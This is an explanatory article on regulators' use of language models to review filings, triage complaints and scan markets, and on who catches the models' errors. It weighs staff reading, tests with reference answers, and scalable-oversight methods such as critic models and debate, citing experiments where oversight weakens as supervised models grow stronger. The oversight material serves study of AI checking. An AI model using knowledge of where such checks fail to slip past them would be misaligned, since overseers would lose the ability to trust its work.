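# Regulators' use of language models in supervision, and who checks the results

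## What regulators use language models for, and how a check can fail

Supervision is a regulator's continuing examination of whether the firms or products under it meet the rules. Banking authorities supervise banks, medicines agencies supervise drugs and the companies that make them, and competition authorities monitor companies with market power. Much of this work is reading, and regulators have begun to use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for some of it. These models make mistakes, and people disagree about who or what should catch them: the official who uses the tool, staff who still read the documents themselves, tests and further models, or outside bodies such as auditors and courts.

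A supervisor knows a firm largely from documents that the firm supplies. The **regulated party**, meaning the firm or person that must answer to the regulator, produces **filings**, which are documents that it submits or publishes because a rule requires it. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), a stocktake for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, the Basel institution that serves central banks), mentions annual disclosures, insurance policies, minutes of board meetings and recovery plans, in which a large bank sets out how it would restore its finances under severe stress. Inspectors who visit a firm also have many of the firm's own papers to read. Some filings are written by outsiders who are only partly independent. Payment companies, for example, submit yearly assurance reports by external auditors, whom the companies generally hire and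 pay. If the text shows a breach at all, the wording often comes from the regulated party, which has the least reason to draw attention to it.

Regulators receive more material than their staff can analyse by hand. After the financial crisis of 2008 exposed gaps in supervisors' data, authorities demanded much more reporting and then had to analyse it, according to CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from a research partnership housed at the World Bank. BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), written for the G20 finance ministers, says that extracting information by hand from news stories, bank files and supervisory reviews is labour-intensive and becomes close to impossible as volumes grow. Format adds to the difficulty, since the payment companies' reports arrive as scanned pages, slides or tables with no common layout. Regulators had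 software for searching text well before language models. The US Federal Reserve's LEX, for example, helps supervisors find relevant passages across millions of files. Language models are attractive because one system can summarise, translate, compare and answer questions in ordinary words, with little or no extra training for each job.

### Three tasks

In **document review**, a tool reads filings to summarise them, extract facts or compare them with the rules. One authority in Prenio's survey built such a tool for payment companies' assurance reports. A character-recognition module converts each report, including text in images and tables, to plain text. A language model then summarises the text by topic and rates compliance with the regulations. Supervisors use a dashboard of the results to choose which companies to concentrate on in coming examinations and to identify those that may deserve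 enforcement action. The tool saves reading time, but it also influences which companies examiners look at. Another authority is developing a tool for recovery plans that leaves more to staff. It checks that the required elements are present, classifies them, gives its reasons and lists the points that need a person's review. Supervisors make the final evaluation.

**Complaint triage** means sorting incoming complaints by subject and urgency to decide which ones a person sees first. Namibia plans to use generative AI, the class of systems that includes language models, to take in, process and analyse consumer complaints, according to the Center for Financial Inclusion. CGAP reports similar plans by authorities elsewhere in emerging and developing economies. Complaints are especially useful to a supervisor because the regulated party did not write them. If a model sorts a complaint wrongly,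 staff may overlook the only account that contradicts the regulated party's filing.

**Surveillance** is continuous scanning of trades, messages, websites or reports for signs of a breach. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission uses AI tools to find illegal or misleading online promotions and unlicensed "finfluencers" (people who give financial tips on social media). A hit can lead to a takedown or a public alert. Project Ellipse, a BIS experiment, used machine learning to match names in news reports with regulators' watchlists and flagged the relevant articles to supervisors in real time.

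The tasks involve different material, but each divides a large amount of text into a part that a person will look at soon and a part that may go unread.

### How a model produces a summary or a flag

Given an instruction and a document, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step, whether the result is a long summary or a one-word flag such as "non-compliant". The software usually makes each pick partly at random, favouring the likelier options, so two runs on the same report can differ. Where "compliant" and "partly compliant" are about equally probable, the verdict can change between runs. Setting the software always to take the likeliest option reduces the variation but may not remove it, because tiny differences in the computation can change which of two nearly equal options ranks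 first. The same process explains **hallucination**, a false statement presented with apparent confidence, because an invented clause number can be as plausible a continuation as the real one. The BIS expects hallucinations to become rarer as models improve but thinks them difficult to eliminate, and it concludes that people must supervise the output.

Many regulators' tools add retrieval. Before the model answers, a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of approved documents, such as the authority's own rulebook, and gives them to the model with the question, so the answer can include references. This helps prevent invented or out-of-date answers, since the model has the current rule and the official can open the cited paragraph. Prenio's account of one such chatbot credits the references with "eliminating the 'black-box' phenomenon", which claims too much. A reference shows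 the official where to check a statement, but the search may have missed other passages that mattered, and the model can misread the right paragraph. Another authority is adding ranking by meaning and a dictionary of acronyms. This is sensible, because a search program that does not connect an abbreviation with its full name may miss the rule altogether. Omissions are a more serious problem, because a summary that leaves out an auditor's reservation contains no statement about it to which a reference could be attached.

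### How far the tools have spread

Prenio's survey ran from January to March 2025, and 42 financial authorities replied. Of these, 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, including 12 that were using it. Only one had a tool that staff must use to complete a supervisory process; at most of the others, officials used the tools at their own discretion. The respondents belonged to an informal network on supervisory technology, so they were probably keener on such tools than regulators in general. Those using generative AI applied it to modest tasks: drafting and editing reports, summarising and translating. They often used public products such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. Tools for reviewing documents were mostly still in development or on trial.

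Respondents most often named user acceptance and inaccurate output as obstacles to building the tools into supervision. Yet some also listed more accurate information among the benefits, which Prenio found surprising. One explanation in the survey report is that authorities worry less about hallucination while a tool is an optional reference aid than they would if officials had to use it. That is reasonable as long as officials also read the source, but less so when they use the tool to choose what to read.

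A wider survey, the *State of SupTech Report 2025* by the Cambridge SupTech Lab and Digital Transformation Solutions, followed later in 2025. It includes replies that year from 148 authorities in 105 countries, according to Lehtmets (2025) in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*. "Suptech" is short for supervisory technology. The report's most repeated figure, cited by the World Economic Forum (2025) among others, is that 197 authorities have at least one suptech tool, compared with 54 in 2022. Suptech tools include dashboards and other software with no language model. The figure must also draw on earlier rounds of the survey, since it exceeds the number of authorities that answered in 2025. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, in a 2026 article for S&P Global, give the much lower figures for generative AI alone.

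Two surveys from 2026 count all kinds of AI. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey of regulators, financial firms and AI vendors conducted for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Central Banking, a trade publication, reports its yearly benchmark in *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026).

| Source | Regulators | Technology | Result |
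|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández and colleagues, from the 2025 suptech report | 148 | Generative AI | 36% not yet applicable to their work, 30% exploring, 16% running pilots, 16% in limited deployment, 2% in sustained deployment |
| Garvey and colleagues | 130 | Any AI | 48% exploring or not engaged, 33% piloting, 18% scaling up |
| Central Banking | 35 | Any AI in supervision | 26 using it, 9 not |

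The gap between 2% and roughly three-quarters is smaller than it looks because the surveys measure different things. The 2%, about three of the 148 authorities, had reached sustained deployment of generative AI. The benchmark counts any use of AI, and the most common use was summarising. Its figure for the year before was 24.2%, and a change in who replied may explain some of the increase. Together, the surveys suggest that many supervisors have access to a model but few have built their procedures around one.

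Garvey and colleagues also found that 31% of regulators were piloting or using AI for market surveillance and detecting misconduct. Most regulators (65%) build on models from outside suppliers, and 48% use OpenAI's.

News reports from June to December 2026 point towards heavier use of AI by regulators. In June the International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together securities regulators, declared suptech "no longer experimental", though Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026) dates the underlying survey of 49 authorities to early 2025. In October Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, raised the prospect of AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, helping staff to review cases and spot gaps in intelligence. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026),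 which was based on a draft of his speech, reported that human specialists would still make difficult judgements. By November supervisors were warning that AI "toys" need proper embedding, according to Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026). In early December *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communication.

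Accounts of these tools tend to measure the benefit in time saved. Fernández and colleagues report that Italy's securities regulator used text-analysis software to cut its analysis of sustainability claims in green bond documents from four hours to ten minutes, and that an AI agent at an unnamed central bank cut a risk review from a week to less than a day. These figures don't show how many problems the software missed. Measuring that takes a separate and more laborious trial, such as the Australian one that scored machine-written summaries against staff work. In the survey by Garvey and colleagues, 63% of regulators said the value of their AI was hard to measure.

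### Missed cases and false alarms

Suppose an authority receives 1,000 assurance reports in a year, and 40 of them contain evidence of a real breach. Its tool flags 50 reports, and 30 of those contain such evidence.

The other 20 flags are **false alarms**, which mark something that is not a problem. For example, the tool might flag a company because its auditor describes a breach that the company fixed two years ago. The ten breaches that the tool does not flag are **missed cases**, such as a shortfall in customers' money that the auditor mentions only in a footnote to a scanned table.

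**Precision** is the share of flags that are real problems. Here it is 30 out of 50, or 60%. **Recall** is the share of real problems that the tool flags. Here it is 30 out of 40, or 75%, so the tool misses a quarter of the companies in breach. An authority can usually raise one by letting the other fall. A tool that flagged all 1,000 reports would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 4%, and examiners would still have to check every report.

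Staff discover false alarms in their normal work, when they open a flagged report and find nothing wrong. After 50 reports the authority knows the tool's precision without having run a test. The ten missed cases are among 950 reports that nobody has a reason to open, and the authority needs to know how many there are to calculate recall. It could estimate this by reading a random sample. If staff read 100 unflagged reports, twice the number the tool flagged, they would find one missed case on average, and about one time in three they would find none. A sample with no missed cases would not prove much. Even with 26 missed cases, which would put recall at only 54%, a sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

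Banks' own monitoring for money laundering is lopsided in the same way. It runs mostly on fixed rules, not language models, and the BIS reports that 95% or more of the alerts are commonly false. The BIS gives no matching percentage for the laundering that those rules miss in real payments. It does give detection rates for Project Aurora, an experiment that compared the rules with machine learning. Aurora could measure them because it used synthetic data, in which the designers knew which transactions were criminal. Machine learning on pooled data found up to three times as many complex schemes as the rules did, with up to 80% fewer false alarms.

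The BIS describes a two-step routine for cleaning statistical data, in which a model picks out suspicious entries and experts review them and send back corrections. These corrections cover only the entries the model picked, so it gets no feedback on the ones it missed unless somebody also searches by hand.

In practice, missed cases tend to surface through events such as a customer's complaint, an employee's disclosure or a firm's failure. *Supervisory screening with large language models* (2026), a BIS bulletin, uses such events to test a procedure that ranks possible divergences between the capital rules and the prospectuses of Additional Tier 1 bonds, which absorb losses when a bank is in trouble. On anonymised documents from Credit Suisse and Yes Bank, the procedure recovered differences that had later mattered in disputes over who bore the losses. This is a good test of whether the procedure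 can find something important, but weak evidence on recall, because the disputes had already shown which clauses mattered at those two banks, and no such events have identified them at banks that are still sound.

Instead of waiting for events, a regulator can score an output against a **reference answer**, which experts have settled independently. Two senior examiners might each read the same 200 assurance reports without seeing the tool's results, then resolve their differences and agree a list of breaches. This requires examiners to do the reading that the tool was supposed to save, and they may overlook something too.

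Having a person review the tool's output before a decision takes fewer resources, but it is vulnerable to **automation bias**, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or to assume all is well when it flags nothing, despite evidence that should prompt doubt. For example, an examiner who has three letters from customers unable to withdraw their money might see "compliant" on the dashboard and move on to the next company. CGAP lists automation bias among the main risks for authorities that adopt these tools. A missing flag is harder to catch than a wrong one, which at least gives the examiner something to dispute.

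A second model could reread what the first one passed. How much that helps depends on **error correlation**, which is how much more often two checkers fail on the same cases than they would by chance. If the second model also misses ten of the 40 breaches, but its misses are unrelated to the first model's, the two together will miss two or three. If both models fail on the same scanned footnotes, they will miss all ten.

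Researchers on AI safety use the term **scalable oversight** for methods of judging AI work that people could not check unaided, usually with help from other AI. A supervisor with no time to read a 900-page recovery plan might have one model assess it and another criticize the assessment, each citing pages, and then read only the pages on which they disagree, perhaps a dozen. If neither model notices a problem, the pages the supervisor reads will not show it.

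## The views that rely on staff: officials check the output, or do the reading themselves

Two of the competing views rely on a regulator's own staff to catch the model's mistakes. Supporters of the first would let a model read filings and flag problems, provided that an official makes the decision and takes responsibility for it. Supporters of the second want officials to keep reading the filings themselves until someone shows that a tool can do it just as well. Both groups accept that models make mistakes, but they disagree about how well an official can judge a document that only the model has read.

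### Let the model read and an official decide

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for this arrangement in Britain. The board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked Sheldon Mills, a departing FCA official, how AI might change retail finance by 2030, and his report includes advice on the regulator's own use of AI. It describes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, each named after the role left to the person. At the "Consultant" level, for example, the agent does most of the work and consults the official.

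| Level | Division of work | Mills's examples for the FCA |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person does the task and uses AI as a tool | Searching, summarising, drafting, checking |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together | The same tasks as for Operator |
| Consultant | The AI leads and asks the person for guidance | Tracking signs of risk, linking evidence across firms, proposing further enquiries |
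| Approver | The AI prepares actions and the person authorises the key steps | Preparing information requests, findings and supervisory actions; escalating unusual cases |
| Observer | The AI acts within limits set in advance and the person monitors the results | None |

Mills advises the FCA to develop its tools as far as the Consultant and Approver levels, but not Observer. At the Observer level, a person no longer makes the individual decisions, which Mills thinks makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, audit what happened and give redress. He describes the Consultant level in two ways. In one place the person decides, and in another the AI leads while the person gives guidance. He is firmer about the FCA, where he leaves key decisions to human supervisors.

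A firm now works out what the rules require, assembles its evidence and sends it in. A supervisor reads it, compares it with what the FCA expects and asks follow-up questions. Mills wants agents to support more of this work. Suppose a payment company files its yearly assurance report. An agent would rank it by urgency among the other submissions and check its evidence against the FCA's expectations. If the company had left out its bank reconciliations for March, the agent would draft a request for them and add the gap to a log of open issues. The supervisor would then approve, change or reject the request.

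The FCA's board and executives will decide how much of this advice to adopt, and they seem inclined to adopt a good deal. On 19 October 2026 the FCA announced that it plans to become an "agentic regulator" and automate more of its supervisory work, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. Three days later, Nikhil Rathi spoke at the City Dinner in London about using agents for casework, without giving a timetable. In the draft of the speech, as EconoTimes reported it, agents would bring together firms' returns and the FCA's intelligence for each case. Specialists would still make some judgements, including those about AI-driven market manipulation and risks to the wider financial system.

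Under its 2026/27 work programme, the FCA is building a tool to speed up authorisations, the decisions on which firms may do regulated business, and promises to do so with "our people remaining at the heart of decision-making". It also plans to have generative AI review documents that firms send in. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA annual work programme 2026/27* links that plan to successful testing. The FCA therefore already accepts part of the opposing case, that a tool should pass a test before staff rely on it. It matters whether the test compares the tool with officials who have read the same documents, or only measures whether users find it helpful.

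### Why supporters think an official's decision is enough

Much of the argument is about accountability. A regulator can fine a firm, restrict its business or refuse it permission to operate. The firm can demand reasons and contest them, and legislators can ask the regulator's leaders why they acted or failed to act. Officials can give reasons and bear the consequences of a bad decision, and those who know a decision will carry their name also have a motive to check the evidence. Nobody can discipline a model, and the explanation it writes afterwards may not describe how it reached its answer.

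British financial firms already work under a rule of this sort. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives responsible for particular parts of a firm's business, whatever software the firm uses there. Mills reports that no firm asked him to change this, though many are working out how to comply as they automate more. He also wants the FCA's own use of AI to meet the standards it expects of firms. Yet his supervisory plan gives responsibility to "human supervisors" in general. A regulator that took the argument from accountability seriously would name the official responsible for each tool and each type of decision.

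Supporters also point out that many rules leave room for judgement, such as the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Two lenders might report the same overcharging. If one found the error itself and repaid everyone within a month, while the other waited for complaints, a supervisor could reasonably send the first a letter and investigate the second. The relevant facts may come from a telephone call or the firm's past conduct rather than the filing. Mills warns that models can answer similar questions differently and that a firm may have to explain why it treated one customer differently from another. A regulator owes firms a similar explanation for treating them differently, and an official who has weighed the facts can give one.

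Expert staff are scarce, and the FCA expects to take on about 60,000 legal, accountancy and company-service businesses for anti-money-laundering supervision. The reform still needs legislation, and EconoTimes reports that the FCA expects to phase it in from late 2028 to 2030. If each business filed one document a year, reading them would occupy about 38 full-time staff at an hour per document, or 300 at a day per document. The FCA has proposed raising its minimum and flat fees by only 1%, so it is unlikely to hire on that scale. *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (Slaughter and May, 2026) suggests that the most pressing question may be whether supervisory capacity can keep up with the technology.

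So if a model doesn't read the documents, often nobody will. A tool that misses a quarter of the breaches still finds three-quarters of those in documents that staff would never have opened. This is probably the strongest argument for letting models read, but it doesn't justify taking officials off documents that they read now. The figure of 38 people also shows that when there is said to be too much for staff to read, sometimes nobody has budgeted for enough staff.

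Regulators receive too much trading data for staff to read it all. *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) describes plans to explore agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where the FCA handles a billion rows of data a day. A person reading one row every second would need more than 30 years to read one day's data. Even firm defenders of human reading have to let machines do the first pass on trading data, and their dispute with the FCA is about documents and complaints.

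Mills adds that some problems do not show up in any single firm's papers. Suppose a dozen lenders use the same AI model to assess borrowers, and its supplier releases an update that makes it slightly too lenient. Each lender might notice a few more missed payments and dismiss them. A supervisor who read all twelve files carefully, one after another, could dismiss them too. Software that compared results across the lenders every week would be more likely to spot the common change.

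Rathi makes a similar case for speed. He told the City Dinner that regulators who respond to each new threat only by writing rules will be "stuck chasing yesterday's market" (quoted in Lyon, 2026, *Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns*). If threats change faster than the rules, supervisors have to notice harm early, and reading documents once a year is a slow way to do that.

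### Where the official's approval stops

An official at the Approver level approves only the actions that the agent proposes. In the earlier example of 1,000 assurance reports, the official would see a proposed action for each of the 50 reports the tool flagged and none for the other 950, which include the ten missed cases. In effect, the agent would decide to take no action on those 950 reports without anyone's approval.

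This makes the line between Approver and Observer less clear than Mills's table of roles suggests. His Approver-level agents would monitor firms continuously and escalate outliers to supervisors. The supervisor is already an observer for everything the agents do not escalate. Mills would also automate "routine, lower-risk processes", but a tool may decide which filings count as low-risk. He leaves engagement with firms to supervisors, except for communication between the FCA's agents and the firms' own. An FCA agent could therefore ask a question, receive an answer from a bank's agent and close the matter before anyone at the FCA or the bank had seen it.

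Supporters can fix some of this. An authority could make a named official answerable for the unflagged reports as well as the flagged ones. That official would then have good reason to read a random sample and ask how the tool had ranked the rest. Mills recommends audit and escalation procedures. He also says human oversight is "not a simple safeguard", since it weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack information or rely too readily on the model. He was writing about firms, but this applies equally to a supervisor with 50 draft requests to approve by Friday.

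### Keep staff reading until a tool matches them

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, takes a much stricter position on nuclear power. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to ban generative AI from that process. It argues that these systems are often inaccurate, invent facts and overgeneralise scientific conclusions, and that even a tiny error could compromise a safety threshold and expose people to radiation. If a report said that a valve held under pressure in tests at 200°C, for instance, a summary that the valve "withstands the pressure" would overgeneralise by leaving out the temperature, which an engineer needs to know.

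A ban goes further than asking for proof, but most of these objections are about accuracy, and a good enough tool could in principle meet them. Some of the evidence is also old. AI Now cites a test from November 2024 in which models answered short factual questions from memory. The test is little guide to how a late-2026 model would perform when given the safety report.

The US Department of Energy recently tried AI on documents for reactor licensing and found that the tool needed to improve at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*. A plant normally runs within the operating range and must not cross the safety limit. A reviewer who confused the two could approve a reactor with no margin between them. The department's tool helps prepare licensing documents and does not judge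 them, but a tool for reviewing them would have to make the same distinction.

The AI Now Institute makes its longer case in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf. Guerra has worked for decades with American, British and international nuclear regulators. She and Khlaaf see the use of AI in licensing as part of a wider loosening of nuclear regulation. They believe this loosening serves AI companies' demand for electricity and may lead regulators to tolerate more exposure to radiation. A tool's purpose affects how well people will check its output. If managers bring one in to shorten approvals, a reviewer who spends three weeks verifying its output defeats that purpose and will probably be criticised for it. The FCA's authorisation tool is also meant to save time, though mistakenly approving a lender would do far less harm than mistakenly approving a reactor.

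A newsletter article, *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, compares the checks on AI tools with the rules for nuclear material. When a plant's records of its material do not balance, work can stop until staff restore controls and reconcile the figures. No equivalent procedure exists for the AI that helps to write the documentation. A person reads the output, which the article calls "not a safeguards regime". Because the article objects to missing verification, a tested procedure for resolving discrepancies might meet the objection without staff doing all the reading. The Department of Energy plans a separate tool to record and resolve discrepancies.

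### Reasons that would survive a better model

The argument that officials should do the reading because they are more accurate weakens with each new model. The Australian trial, in which staff wrote better summaries than a model from 2023, is already weak evidence for it. Officials also have other reasons to keep reading, which depend much less on how often the model is wrong.

Supervisors learn their trade by reading. A new examiner who works through 100 recovery plans sees how ordinary banks describe their weak points and which promises are standard. Years later, that examiner may notice that a plan relies on selling a subsidiary that no rival could afford to buy. If a tool selects the plans, the examiner mainly sees plans with problems the tool can already recognise, and learns from summaries what a normal plan looks like. Mills's glossary calls this danger "cognitive erosion", meaning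 a gradual loss of knowledge, judgement or confidence through sustained reliance on AI. He recommends training in supervisory skills as well as in AI, but although a course could teach the rules, it is a poor substitute for reading many plans.

The loss would also be slow to appear. The officials who check a new tool in 2026 learned by reading documents themselves, so a trial this year tests the tool with reviewers whose skills it may later erode. Ten years on, an authority might be following the same procedure with much weaker reviewers. It would also find the next tool harder to test, because experts have to read documents unaided to produce reference answers.

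That does not mean every official must read every filing. Supervisors may lose little by no longer copying capital ratios into spreadsheets, just as accountants lost little by giving up long addition. An authority could have trainees read a full set of plans each year without the tool, or have experienced staff read a random tenth. Those who want officials to keep reading need to explain which kinds of reading build judgement and how much is enough.

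Depending on the output, checking a tool's work can take as long as doing the reading without it. If a tool reports that a bank's capital ratio is 12.4% and cites page 31, an official can confirm it in a minute. If it reports that the auditor expressed no reservations, the official has to read the auditor's whole report to be sure, so the tool saves no time. For statements of that kind, an authority can't have both the time saving and a full check, though supporters of AI review often count the hours saved as a benefit and the official's check as the safeguard.

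Finally, someone who has not read a document is poorly placed to challenge what others say about it. If the model's summary repeats as fact a firm's claim to be compliant, a supervisor who has read only the summary has no grounds for doubt unless a complaint or a tip arrives from elsewhere. Two officials who have read a recovery plan can disagree about whether it would work, and one can put a dissent on the record. If they have read only a summary, they can still argue about what to do, but neither can point out that it left something out. This is a serious difficulty for the argument from accountability, because an official can sign a decision and answer for it without having had any way of knowing that it was wrong.

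### What each side would have to show

Those who support letting the model read filings have to show that officials catch a useful share of its errors in the time they have, including errors in confident, well-written output. They also need a method for handling filings that the tool doesn't flag. Their case is fairly easy to make where nobody read the documents before, since the tool only has to find enough real breaches to justify the work its false alarms create. Where staff already read the documents, they have to compare officials working with the tool against the staff this arrangement would replace. Neither a high score for the tool alone nor a policy requiring a signature would settle that comparison.

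Those who want staff to go on reading also have to show that staff, when working at their normal speed, make fewer mistakes than the tool, or at least less harmful ones. Officials get tired, skim and miss footnotes. If they argue that the tools erode skill, they have to show that officials who use them get worse at the job and that reading a sample would not prevent it. If they want a tool that "matches" staff, they should say in advance what would count as a match. Suppose two examiners, working unaided, miss 12 of the 40 breaches in those 1,000 reports, and the tool misses ten. The tool passes on a simple count, but a supervisor might still prefer the examiners if their 12 were late signatures and the tool's ten included missing customer money.

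## The views that rely on tests, further models or outside bodies

To compare a tool with two examiners in that way, somebody has to know where all 40 breaches are. Supporters of a third view would base the checking on tests like this, where the answers are already known. They think an authority can measure how often a tool errs before anyone relies on it, and can then have other models do some of the checking. Supporters of a fourth view don't object to tests, but they don't want a regulator to set and mark its own. They say auditors, courts and legislators must check the tools.

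### Tests with known answers

Some British regulators already test their tools. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Its June 2026 article, *Innovating With Generative AI in the DRCF Member Regulators*, says that several of the four have built early versions of an evaluation framework. Staff first write down the task that the tool should support, then assemble test questions, the documents needed to answer them and reference answers. They score the tool's outputs on criteria fixed in advance, such as accuracy, substance and correct citation, and the tool passes if it reaches a threshold.

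For the payment companies' assurance reports, one question might be whether the auditor found a shortfall in customers' money. The reference answer might be "yes, £2.1 million on 14 March, page 31". A tool that answered "no" would fail that question. Under a strict criterion, a tool that gave the right sum but cited the wrong page would also fail it.

Supporters of testing argue that a score for one tool on one task is more useful than a general opinion about whether models are trustworthy. Staff can repeat the test when a supplier changes the model. For sensitive work, they can also use it to choose between a leading commercial model and one that runs on the authority's own computers.

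The DRCF admits that test materials and reference answers take a long time to prepare, and that the frameworks work best where the requirements are easy to put into words. The second limit matters more for supervision, because experts who can quickly agree on whether a recovery plan names the subsidiary the bank would sell may never agree on whether the sale is realistic.

A tool that flagged none of the 1,000 assurance reports would classify 960 of them correctly. It would pass a 90% accuracy threshold while missing every breach, so the authority also needs a separate score for recall. A tool could also pass by luck. On a 200-question test with a 90% threshold, a tool with a true accuracy of 88% would pass about one time in five, and staff who kept rewording the instructions and retesting might well get it through. The DRCF's members partly guard against this by trying a refined instruction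 on a different set of documents before teams share it.

A model that scores well on a test may perform worse in daily work. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance. British government guidance, CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), asks for continuous checks on the model and the whole system around it. In the assurance-report tool, for example, the language model might read text almost perfectly while the character-recognition module drops the footnotes. A test that gave the model clean text would not reveal the problem.

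### Using one model to check another

Supporters of this view turn to scalable oversight when nobody has a reference answer. Its main methods build on one another, and a question about a bond can illustrate them.

Suppose a capital rule requires holders of a bank's Additional Tier 1 bonds to bear losses if the authority decides that the bank would fail without a write-down or without public support. Under clause 7 of the bank's 300-page prospectus, a write-down follows if the authority decides it is "necessary to prevent insolvency". A supervisor wants to know whether the clause narrows the rule. The answer from a first model is that it doesn't, because both texts leave the decision to the authority.

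The simplest addition is a critic, a second model that receives the question, the documents and the first answer, and checks the answer for mistakes. Here its critique is that clause 7 does not mention public support. A bank with sound assets but no cash might survive on a government guarantee without being close to insolvency, and in that case the rule would make the bondholders bear losses but the clause would not. The supervisor now has two short passages to compare. Saunders and colleagues in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues in 2024, found that such critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and computer code, although critics sometimes reported flaws that did not exist.

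Debate lets the first model reply to the critic. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute. In the bond example, the first model points to clause 19, in which holders accept any write-down the authority orders under banking law. The critic answers that clause 19 covers only powers in force when the bank issued the bonds, and that the legislature added the power over public support two years later. The supervisor, acting as judge, looks up the two dates. If the critic is right about the dates and the wording of clause 19, the prospectus narrows the rule.

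The judge can also be a model, often a smaller and cheaper one. Researchers use the term weak-to-strong supervision for a weaker system supervising a stronger one. In AI training, the stronger model can learn from the weaker judge's verdicts, which serve as rewards. A regulator would more likely use the verdicts to decide which disputes an official sees. An official with 20 minutes is also a weak judge compared with a model that has processed all 300 pages. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's help could bring non-experts closer to expert judgement on difficult questions.

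### When a judge does no better with help

In later experiments, a critic or a debate sometimes helped the judge and sometimes had no effect. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. In one arrangement, which researchers call consultancy, the judge saw only the stronger model's defence of its own answer. In the other, it also saw arguments from a critic that could agree or disagree.

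The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge's score, which combines precision and recall on right and wrong answers, rose by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. In the pairings where the critic didn't help, the judges did much less checking after receiving its objections, and summarised them instead.

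A regulator could test both conditions before buying such a system, using old prospectuses whose meaning lawyers have since settled. But the evidence comes from only five pairings, on tasks whose answers a computer could verify. A single critique gave most of the benefit there, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Further rounds may help more with contracts, because an objection to one clause can look decisive until somebody cites another clause that answers it, whereas a single counterexample can show that a program is wrong.

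In earlier experiments, debate had a larger advantage when only the debaters could read the text than when the judge could read it too. Part of the benefit probably came from the debaters finding the relevant passage for the judge, which would still help a supervisor with no time to read the prospectus.

Debate improved people's accuracy in a more recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The experiments tested 507 non-experts on ten little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from a low 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but participants who heard from only one side did not improve.

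The test was hard because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Even so, more than 40% of judgements were still wrong after the debate, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3% accuracy. A regulator would want higher accuracy before fining a bank, although its supervisors know far more about capital rules than these participants knew about their topics.

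Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had judges deliberate in panels. When a panel's members were alike, outnumbered judges who were right gave in to the majority more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong. The reverse was true on mixed panels, which is a reason not to build a panel from copies of one model.

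Suppliers have since released stronger models than any of these, but they may not make checking more reliable, because the system under supervision improves as well. Engels and colleagues found in 2025 that all the oversight methods they tested, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. A critic's usefulness also depends heavily on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first model.

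### Judging work that has no answer key

In all these experiments somebody knew the right answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, chose a task without one, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Four people scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored it again. For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

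Researchers who had not taken part in that person's discussion agreed with the choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models did about as well as chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little.

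The human results are at least as relevant to a regulator. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues examined the recorded discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would work, and 21% to different weightings of importance, feasibility and novelty. Discussion can correct a misreading but may not resolve the other two kinds of disagreement.

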